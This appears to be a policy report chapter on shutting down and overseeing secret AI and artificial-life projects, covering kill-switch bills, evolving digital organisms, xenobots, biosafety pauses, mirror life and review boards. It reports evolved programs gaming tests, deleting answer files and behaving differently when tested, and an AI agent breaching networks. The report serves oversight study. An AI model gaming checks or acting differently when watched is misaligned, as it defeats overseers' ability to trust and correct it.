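Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which inspired the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill apparently would not have covered it.

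It would do even less about a secret military system. A model that the department builds for itself would not qualify, because the department does not offer it to anyone. A commercial model might qualify, but its developer could truthfully say that it can shut down every copy on its own servers but none on the classified network.

California's proposal, published in mid-November, defines the conditions more carefully. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that state officials could order a model halted on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, while a court reviewed it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked, lift the order when the danger passed and investigate afterwards. Developers would have to show that they can shut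 models down, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the plan covers training runs and agents as well as finished models, and includes regular tests of the shutdown procedures by independent bodies. However, models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable, according to the plan. The recommendations need legislation, and a state almost certainly could not use them to halt a federal military project, though the department could copy the design.

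Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant in a November 4 paper, according to Broadband Breakfast. The criticism is fair for a service that a company runs on its own machines, because the company can already disconnect it by ordinary means. It is less convincing for a classified installation, where the developer cannot disconnect the system and it may be unclear which of several offices can. Even there, the missing safeguards are more likely to be a named person to disconnect the system and a rehearsal than a new device.

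In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen says that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior without other tools. A legal power to order a halt could be one such tool. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported requiring "effective shutdown controls".

Other critics think a mandatory switch would be dangerous. A writer in CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, which officials abandoned after researchers found flaws and the public objected. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also argues that the switch would create new risks. Their argument is strongest for weapons, because an enemy who found a hidden command that shut down every American drone could disable them all at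 once. Designers can reduce this risk by making each unit control its own systems and by requiring two people to approve a wider shutdown, though this would make shutdowns somewhat slower.

The Center for a New American Security proposed a related idea in 2024, AI chips that run only while they hold a valid license. The chips would stop when the license expired, so a halt would need no signal. According to Axios, the group accepts that existing versions would need hardening against attempts to get around them. A license that expired during a battle would also be a serious fault.

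According to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fox News that emergency overrides at different layers could help with some problems, but that no single switch would fix them all because some systems will run on computers outside American control. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that shutdown proposals leave it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. A secret project has an advantage here, because a department that runs its own network can settle all three questions in an internal order without waiting for Congress.

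### Whether a halt helps rivals

The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment to a cybersecurity bill on the standard strategic ground that blocking models in Britain would not stop others from building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. The article, written by an executive at a software company, favors having organizations learn to revoke one agent's access without disturbing everything else. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes a blunter version of the government's objection, that systems created in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway.

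Toner rejects this reasoning when Americans apply it to China. She objects when companies call their own technology incredibly dangerous and then say they must continue because China would do the same, though she does not propose trusting China.

How much a halt helps a rival depends on what is halted and for how long. Stopping one maintenance agent for an afternoon does not help China. A two-week pause in training takes up about 4 percent of a year, which could matter in a close race but will rarely decide one. Ending a whole program could help a rival more, and a government that did so because of one fixable fault might regret it. The objection that halts help rivals is therefore a reason to have quick, narrow halts available, so that officials do not have to choose between closing a program and ignoring a warning.

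The objection also assumes that the system is an advantage while it runs. An agent that passes secrets between compartments or breaks into friendly networks may help the enemy more than a pause would. Officials can't know whether the system is doing more harm than good until they investigate, and they may have to stop it first.

Pausing a secret project gives a rival government no new reason to speed up its own work if the rival does not know the project exists. But secrecy also prevents each government from checking whether the other has stopped, so each can tell its own engineers that the other never stops.

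## How state-funded artificial life research is governed

Biologists have paused dangerous work several times since the 1970s, and governments have written detailed rules for experiments with organisms that might escape from a laboratory. Those rules cover only part of artificial life. A program that evolves inside a computer, a robot built from frog cells and an engineered microbe can all behave in ways their makers did not plan, but the law treats them very differently.

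### Digital organisms

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how an error in a single bit could produce parasites in Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulated computer. Each program used short patterns to mark its beginning, its end and its copying instructions. The error turned the marker for the copying instructions into the marker for the end, so the program measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45 to its offspring. When the offspring called for the missing copying instructions, Tierra searched nearby memory for a matching pattern and found one in a neighboring program.

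The parasites broke none of Tierra's rules, because Ray had stopped programs from writing to each other's memory but had let them run each other's code. Other programs later captured the parasites' processing time and drove them to extinction. Some of the survivors evolved to reproduce only in groups, and cheats then invaded those groups.

Switching off mutation did not reliably stop evolution either. Parasites made copying errors that moved pieces of code between programs, so Ray also had to require every program to reproduce exactly.

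Ray ran his evolving programs inside a virtual computer because he feared that, in real machine code, they could become viruses or worms that kept changing and were hard to eradicate. He thought the danger might never arise, since a random change to ordinary code almost always breaks it. Ray wrote in a later paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, that his organisms could not escape. This claim is convincing for a program that can affect nothing outside the simulator, but not for one that can change files on a real machine.

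*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of unexpected results, including some from GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center funded by the Department of Defense, tried GenProg on a broken sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring system then gave perfect scores to it and the programs competing with it.

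Charles Ofria, a researcher in digital evolution, wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that outpaced its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while, then rose. The organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. Ofria varied the inputs, but the organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test.

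Repeating the test would have helped only partly. An organism that performed the tasks half the time would pass ten independent tests about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰), but one that performed them 5 percent of the time would pass all ten in about 60 percent of attempts (0.95¹⁰). Ofria eventually tracked reproduction in the normal environment and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. AI models that recognize a test create a similar difficulty, but their testers often can't measure exactly what they want to prevent, as Ofria could.

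Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often surprises happen. They found that these stories mostly spread by word of mouth, because scientists treat the surprises as bugs and leave them out of papers.

US biosafety rules hardly apply to digital organisms. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the US government considers a concern. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House chose to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

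The exemption is reasonable for most simulations, which can do little harm. But the autonomy directive covers only weapons, so a classified successor to Tierra could be covered by neither set of rules. The officials who authorize systems on military networks would check its security, though no public rule specifically requires them to assess whether it could evolve.

### Robots made of living cells

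In January 2020, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard published *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, the first paper on xenobots. Xenobots are clumps of living cells less than a millimeter wide, named after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. A computer evolved thousands of simulated body shapes and kept those that moved best. Blackiston then built some of these designs by hand from the skin and heart cells of frog embryos. The xenobots moved by the beating of their heart cells and healed after he cut them. Groups of them also swept loose particles into piles, although the computer had selected them for movement.

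The team's 2021 paper, *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, reported that xenobots could reproduce. The researchers put spheres of about 3,000 cells into a dish of loose frog stem cells. As the spheres swam, they pushed the loose cells together, and the larger piles grew within about five days into new swimming clumps. The process usually stopped after one generation, but a C-shaped body that an AI system designed extended it to four.

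Both papers acknowledge money from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The money came from its Lifelong Learning Machines program, which aimed to build AI systems that keep learning while in use. The team published its methods and results openly, so scientists without security clearances could examine them.

Xenobots are hard to predict because their builders choose the shape and leave the rest to the cells. *There’s Plenty of Room Right Here* points out that the same unmodified genome produces a tadpole in one setting and a xenobot in another. *Extracellular Vesicles-Based Drug Delivery Systems*, a review of ways to carry drugs through the body, describes xenobots' path as predictable, while *Wetware network-based AI* describes their behavior as self-organizing in response to their surroundings. Both descriptions can be true in a clean dish, but a patient's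 body would be much less controlled.

Xenobots are currently contained by their biological needs: they live in water for about a week on the food stored in their cells, and they can reproduce only if someone supplies loose stem cells. These limits come from the experiment rather than from legal safeguards, and they may not apply to later designs. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* reports moving clumps grown from adult human airway cells, so frog embryos are not the only source of cells that can form them.

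The main biosafety rules barely apply to xenobots because those rules cover altered genes or dangerous germs, and the original xenobots had neither. A university's animal-welfare committee reviews how the frogs are treated, which is a separate question. Anyone drafting a specific rule would also have to define "xenobot". *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, shows that the inventors disagree about the term. Kriegman uses it to mean any reconfigurable organism, while Blackiston avoids it as nontechnical.

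### Engineered microbes

Microbes reproduce on their own, and each division can introduce a mutation. Cells that lose an engineered restraint often grow faster than cells that keep it, so a culture can evolve away from its design without anyone intending it.

Laboratories use sealed cabinets, filtered air and protective clothing to contain microbes, at four levels of strictness. They can also weaken a strain so that it should die outside the laboratory, but this cannot replace the physical barriers because some cells may survive. For some weakened strains, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used a benchmark of no more than one survivor in 100 million cells. A liter of dense culture can hold a trillion cells, so even a strain that met the benchmark might leave 10,000 survivors.

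The benchmark is a set of guidelines that NIH first issued in 1976, after scientists paused some gene-splicing experiments and met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks. An institution that takes NIH money for gene-splicing research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including projects that others fund. A biosafety committee of at least five people reviews the experiments, and two of them must come from outside the institution to represent the local community. Researchers must report significant accidents to NIH. A company that takes no federal money can generally ignore the guidelines.

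Secret work has no blanket exemption, but the two community members would need clearances to review it. A classified laboratory could find cleared outsiders, though they would probably have ties to the government.

Military laboratories must also register with the Federal Select Agent Program if they hold any pathogen or toxin on its list. The program inspects the laboratories, and the FBI screens their staff. The Department of Defense adds its own safety and security rules.

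These rules did not prevent a serious failure at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that Dugway had supposedly killed with radiation before shipping it. Investigators learned that Dugway had been sending such samples out for more than ten years, to nearly 200 laboratories. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Dugway's staff had tested the samples, but their tests were not sensitive enough to detect small numbers of live spores.

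### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The dispute behind the best-known American pause began in 2011, when two teams with NIH funding reported that they had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had a series of accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus. Together, these two incidents made official assurances about laboratory safety much harder to believe, although neither involved an enhanced virus.

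On October 17, 2014, the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause did not cover tests of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. Agency heads could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH let ten of them continue.

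During the pause, officials wrote a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. A federal advisory board studied the question using a contractor's risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH ended the pause on December 19, 2017, after 38 months, when its parent department adopted the procedure.

The pause had a written scope and a public ending, which OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly lacked. But a new review process ended it, not evidence that the experiments had become safer. The pause also depended on federal money, and its security exemption could have let a secret defense project continue.

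### The order of May 2025 and its successor policy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. It also gave officials 120 days to replace the existing policy, but they took more than 14 months. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Huxiu, the order led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

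The new policy of July 20, 2026, goes further than the 2014 pause. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of work, such as making an agent spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, if serious harm to society could result. It applies to biological agents in general rather than a short list. A single independent body must review borderline proposals, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared their work not dangerous.

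Its rule on unexpected results is the most relevant to loss of control. If work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to "recognize and report" an unexpected result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The penalty punishes carelessness, but it could also make scientists who notice a problem late reluctant to admit it.

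The policy covers every federal agency that conducts or funds life-science research, including research in government laboratories. It does not mention classified work, but on a plain reading it includes secret projects. Agency heads can request a review within 30 days for work critical to national security, but the faster review does not lift the ban. The policy does not require reviewers to hold the clearances needed to examine a special access program, and their annual public report must leave out information that could compromise national security.

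The funding suspension stays in force until agencies issue their guidance and set up the review system. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the planned start and describes experts' fears that the limits will weaken preparations for outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told a magazine, in an article republished by Huxiu, that the policy could be too loose or too strict. The suspended projects support his worry, because they include work on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

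| Rule | Digital organisms | Xenobots | Engineered microbes | Classified projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | No | Only with altered or synthetic genes | Yes, as a condition of funding | No blanket exemption, but reviewers need clearances |
| Select agent rules | No | No | Only listed pathogens and toxins | Yes |
| Policy of July 2026 | Mostly exempt | Apparently not | Yes, if federally funded | Apparently yes |
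| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Only if someone built them as weapons | Yes, unless the purpose is peaceful | Yes, but without inspections |

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping biological agents, "whatever their origin or method of production," without a peaceful or protective purpose. The ban covers organisms made by methods invented since then, and it applies to secret programs. But the treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

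The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. This is probably the clearest known case of a secret state project losing control of a living organism. Officials blamed contaminated meat, the KGB confiscated hospital records, and secrecy hid the cause from the doctors treating the victims. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992, and American and Russian scientists later showed that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

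Outsiders can also find it hard to judge whether research is meant for defense. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed that the United States had secretly tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and built a small germ factory from commercial parts to learn what an enemy could do. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. Some arms-control experts doubted that, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave other countries no means of checking. Two months earlier, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, arguing that they would expose American secrets without catching violators. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance, but no such system appears to be in use.

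### Mirror life

Most of life's large molecules come in only one of two forms, which mirror each other like left and right hands. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned against doing so in the journal *Science* and published a 299-page technical report on the dangers. Immune systems and many bacteria-killing viruses recognize bacteria by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade both and spread without natural checks.

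Several of the 38 had hoped to create mirror organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, and they estimated that the ability to do so was "at least a decade away". Kate Adamala, the paper's lead author, had shared a US National Science Foundation grant to research mirror cells, as Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reports. The group asked funders not to support work on mirror organisms, even those with engineered safeguards, but to keep funding research on individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs (UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, 2024).

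The prediction of catastrophe is inferred from known biology, and no experiment has tested it. British government advisers noted that a bacterium with a reversed structure could also have more difficulty infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026). A precautionary halt still makes sense because the useful molecules do not require a living mirror cell, and a release might be irreversible.

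Euro2day's *Βακτήρια-καθρέφτες απειλούν να εξαφανίσουν τη ζωή στη Γη* describes a June 2025 meeting in Paris where scientists called for international action on mirror bacteria. Scientists held further meetings in Manchester and Singapore. The strongest government response so far is a footnote in the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy, which lists "creation of mirror organisms" among the work it will not fund. Huxiu reports that no government had yet passed a law against such research, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

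Mint credits the voluntary halt on mirror life to five conditions. Researchers agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain. The field was small, its pioneers were willing to give up their own work, no company had invested in it, and no government had made it part of a race with rivals. Military AI currently does not meet at least the last two conditions. The halt is easiest to check in open science, where researchers publish papers and apply for grants. The Straits Times recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. This might expose a private laboratory working toward a mirror organism, but a government that made its own materials in secret would have no orders to screen.

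## Designs for independent oversight of secret AI projects

Scientists could agree not to create mirror life because most of them work in the open, but reviewers of a secret AI project need someone to grant them access, and must then avoid depending on the people who granted it. Five questions help compare oversight designs: who appoints the reviewers, what they may see, whether they can compel an answer, whether they can stop the work, and what the public learns.

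### The nuclear safety board

The best working example is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same political party. By law, the Secretary of Energy must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary.

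The board makes recommendations, which the secretary must answer but may reject. It cannot order a site to stop work. After the department rejected a recommendation about tritium facilities at Savannah River in South Carolina, the board asked for an annual report on safety improvements there, but the department did not deliver the one due in April 2026.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) tells the public far more than a secret program's managers would. Its engineers publish reports on individual sites, and *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) even describes a meeting with a government lawyer about officials' refusals to share information.

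Those refusals are recent. In July 2025, DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had denied it nothing in the previous six months. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) reported delays but no formal denials. In July 2026, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. The board had also lost its quorum when its chair retired on January 31, 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. It had two members in July 2025, and by January 2026 Patricia Lee was the only one, as she still was that July. Without a quorum the board cannot issue formal recommendations, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), although its staff still inspect sites.

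One blocked review concerned electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart nuclear weapons. Faulty testers could send stray electrical energy into a nuclear explosive. In March 2026 officials stopped supporting the review while they considered whether the board had jurisdiction over it.

In a memo dated the day before, senior department officials had claimed that the secretary could refuse access on that ground. DNFSB (2026) replied in a letter of April 29 that the law lets him refuse access only to a person who lacks a clearance or does not need the access for their duties. The secretary had not answered by July. In November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board had complained it could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases in Nevada.

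Officials said they refused the board access to one meeting because it was only for the department's own staff and contractors, and to some reports because these contained unfinished deliberations or covered facilities outside the board's authority. When officials black out whatever they consider irrelevant, they are choosing what the inspector can check, although people do speak less freely in front of an inspector.

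The lost quorum may explain only part of this. Some department officials cited it as a reason for not responding, and the timing fits, but the department was also increasing production and rewriting its safety rules. It had also fought the board when the board was stronger. Insurance Journal (2018) describes a hearing at which the board's staff testified that a new policy had made it harder to get information, including about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos. Congress later made the department and the board sign an agreement on access, and the board now says many of the refusals are inconsistent with it.

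An AI board would probably have this argument more often, because it is harder to draw a boundary around an AI system than around a building. The maintenance agent's managers could call its notes a data-storage matter and say that no AI reviewer needed to see them. A law creating an AI board should therefore let it decide what access it needs, as the nuclear law does. The law should also require any disputed refusal to go to Congress or a judge within days, whereas the nuclear board has to report the refusals it receives to Congress only twice a year.

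### The 1997 memorandum on secret human research

The 1995 advisory committee documented the plutonium injections and other secret experiments on people. On March 27, 1997, President Bill Clinton signed a memorandum, *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research*, in which he told agencies to make the rules for secret studies stricter than those for open ones.

In unclassified research, a review board can sometimes waive the requirement for informed consent. Clinton told agencies to propose a rule forbidding such waivers in classified research. Researchers would also have to tell volunteers that the project was classified and, except in some low-risk studies, which agency was paying for it.

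Each review board would need a member from outside the government. Any member who voted against a study could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the president's science adviser. The adviser could decide the case or convene a new board made up only of outsiders with security clearances. The government would publish the number of secret studies and subjects each year.

The agencies apparently never completed the joint rule. The Departments of Defense and Energy put versions of these protections into their own policies, which their leaders can revise. The memorandum is therefore better as a model than as a precedent. Its most useful idea for AI is the appeal, because one reviewer who kept objecting could take a dispute outside the agency that wanted the project.

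### A board that can refuse

The most detailed AI proposal is *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has taken control of AGI development and put it into a single project. She doesn't argue for or against this, and considers only how to make the project safer. She based the proposal on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, not on trials of any of its parts.

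It has seven features:

- Technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed ability.
- Any technical employee could start an emergency pause.
- A board of civilian experts would approve or reject the riskiest steps.
- An internal audit team would examine safety practices, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe.
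- A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises.
- A verification project would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- A research plan would set limits on using AI to speed up AI research.

To pause training, an employee would instruct a designated senior colleague, whose only role in the pause would be to carry it out. That colleague would stay away from the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of a pause. The employee might have to justify the decision to the audit and risk teams within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. This authority is broader than the stop-work authority at nuclear sites, because employees could also use it when the danger was not to workers.

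The engineer's complaint about the maintenance agent could take 28 days to reach Congress. Urgent warnings would instead travel on a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Less urgent disagreements would go to a three-person panel, ideally of experts from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case, and could appeal the panel's decision. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes protecting staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help an engineer who cannot yet prove a "substantial and specific danger".

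Congress would have to give the board its power by law. A supermajority of the board would have to approve a model at each of four checkpoints: the start of its main training, the end of that training, its first use inside the project, and any grant of access to new systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the developers would bear the burden of proof and would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe enough.

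Requiring a supermajority makes a board less likely to approve a dangerous model but more likely to block a safe one. Suppose five members vote independently, and each has a 40 percent chance of missing a real danger. If approval takes three votes, the board approves the dangerous model about 32 percent of the time. If it takes four, the figure falls to about 9 percent. If the model is safe and each member has a 20 percent chance of wrongly doubting it, the board blocks it about 26 percent of the time under the four-vote rule, compared with 6 percent under the three-vote rule. A supermajority makes sense when a mistaken approval would do much more harm than a mistaken refusal. It helps less if all five members rely on the same misleading briefing, because their errors are no longer independent.

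If a project needs the board's approval to continue, an empty board would stop the project. Vacancies on an advisory board, such as the nuclear board, weaken oversight while the work goes on. The president would therefore have a strong reason to fill the seats, but also a strong reason to choose people who will approve the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. Anyone who thinks a rival is close behind will see this as the plan's greatest weakness, since research might not produce the missing evidence for years.

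The plan is also designed for one enormous project, whereas the Department of Defense has reported 378 AI use cases, too many for five people to review. The checkpoint on new access is probably the easiest part to adopt, because a local reviewer could apply it to a small system. An independent reviewer would then have had to examine the maintenance agent before it got permission to write to a shared folder.

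### Deeks's remedies and a cleared AI board

Ashley Deeks, who described the "double black box" of secrecy and AI, relies more on existing institutions. Her main proposal for Congress is a law, modeled partly on the covert action statute, that would require senior-level approval of high-risk uses of AI in national security and notice to congressional committees. She also wants more technical expertise in government and help from less traditional checks, such as technology companies, allied governments and American states.

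A required signature would make someone senior personally responsible, which is valuable when nobody might otherwise be responsible for a failure. Its weakness is that it depends on what officials count as "high-risk". They would probably include a lethal drone but not the maintenance agent, although the agent may be more likely to surprise them. If committees were only notified, they would also still have Rockefeller's problem of judging a program without expert help.

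Less traditional checks, by allies and companies, have had mixed results. Britain's AI Security Institute found behavior in an American model that had looked less serious in the developer's own tests, but allies see only the systems that Washington chooses to share. Companies can act as a check because they know their models well, but Anthropic lost government business after insisting on limits, and contractors must now tell the White House when Congress asks them questions.

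In a 2024 article for Just Security, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union proposed an independent body to oversee national security AI, modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board but with a broader mandate. Its members and staff would be able to read secret files and publish what they safely could. The privacy board's 2014 report on phone records supports this design, but the board lost its quorum in 2025, which is a good reason not to copy it exactly.

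### What the government has built

The government's steps in the autumn of 2026 were much smaller. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

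The accord covers the right subjects, and its second promise directly addresses what happened at Hugging Face. But it is voluntary, and Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as self-policing. None of its reported terms lets an auditor enter a classified network, and a supplier that cannot access its own installed model could not give an auditor access anyway. The agencies that use the companies' models in secret apparently made no promises of their own.

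On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The other leaders include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Defense Department, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

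The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that members will also examine how people report AI breaches and hacks, and how agencies could respond better under their existing powers. The members could use that review to recommend a classified incident repository.

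No public account describes the force itself as having any power to inspect a secret project, demand its logs or stop it. Clayton and Michael have considerable authority over secret AI through their regular jobs, but that makes them supervisors rather than independent reviewers. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He may be right, but that view fits poorly with a role in which he might have to delay a program.

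The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5 to work with Clayton's. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the new task force will coordinate enforcement against foreign governments, criminals and companies that misuse AI. This role does not obviously cover a government system that its own staff cannot control.

| Design | Who appoints the reviewers | What they may see | Can they compel an answer? | Can they stop work? | What the public learns |
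|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety board | President and Senate | By law, whatever the board considers necessary | Yes in law, less so in practice | No | Recommendations, site reports and refusals |
| 1997 memorandum | The institution or agency doing the research | The proposed study | Yes, before approving it | Yes, by rejecting it | Yearly number of studies and subjects |
| Board for an AGI project | Probably President and Senate | As much as contractors on site | Yes | Yes | Mostly left open |
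| Deeks's statute | No new reviewers | Notices of high-risk uses | Through existing powers of Congress | Senior officials could refuse approval | Little directly |
| Board modeled on the privacy board | Probably President and Senate | Classified records | Partly | No | Unclassified reports |
| White House accord | Not clear from public accounts | Companies' systems | No legal power | No | Not clear from public accounts |
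| Super Intelligence Force | President | No new access announced | No power announced | No power announced | Possibly its report |

### Who controls the reviewers

Every new board in the table would depend on the president, who can leave seats empty or choose agreeable members. Trump has also shown, at the privacy board, that he is willing to dismiss members. Letting Congress choose the members would make a board more independent of the president but limit its power. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about campaign finance, that officials appointed by congressional leaders cannot enforce federal law. Congress could probably appoint people to advise on a secret AI project, but almost certainly not people with the power to halt one.

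One design has two bodies, a presidential board that can stop work and a smaller group chosen by Congress that can see the same files and report to congressional committees. The congressional group would notice if the board stopped doing its job. It would also need offices, staff and clearances, which the executive branch would still grant.

Reviewers can also lose their independence without pressure from the president. Very few people understand both frontier models and secret programs, and many of them have worked for an AI company or would like to. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent testing groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and judging candidates by their knowledge of catastrophic risks. This would exclude people who have never thought about those risks, but critics could say that it selects people who already believe in them.

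Clinton's right of appeal offers some protection if reviewers lose their independence. Suppose each of five reviewers has only a 30 percent chance of remaining independent. A majority vote is then a poor safeguard, because the chance that at least three remain independent is about 16 percent. But one reviewer is enough to appeal, and the chance that at least one remains independent is about 83 percent. The appeal has to go to someone outside the project's chain of command, or the dissenter will lose the appeal as well as the vote.

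The larger problem with a centralized project is that whoever controlled AI more capable than anyone else's might use it against political opponents at home. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves most of this problem outside her scope and confines the board as far as possible to technical safety, so that five unelected experts do not make foreign policy. This limit is sensible, but the board might then have no grounds to object to a model that reliably did something tyrannical. Congress and the courts would have to deal with that, which they could do only if they were told or found out about it.

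### Leaks and delay

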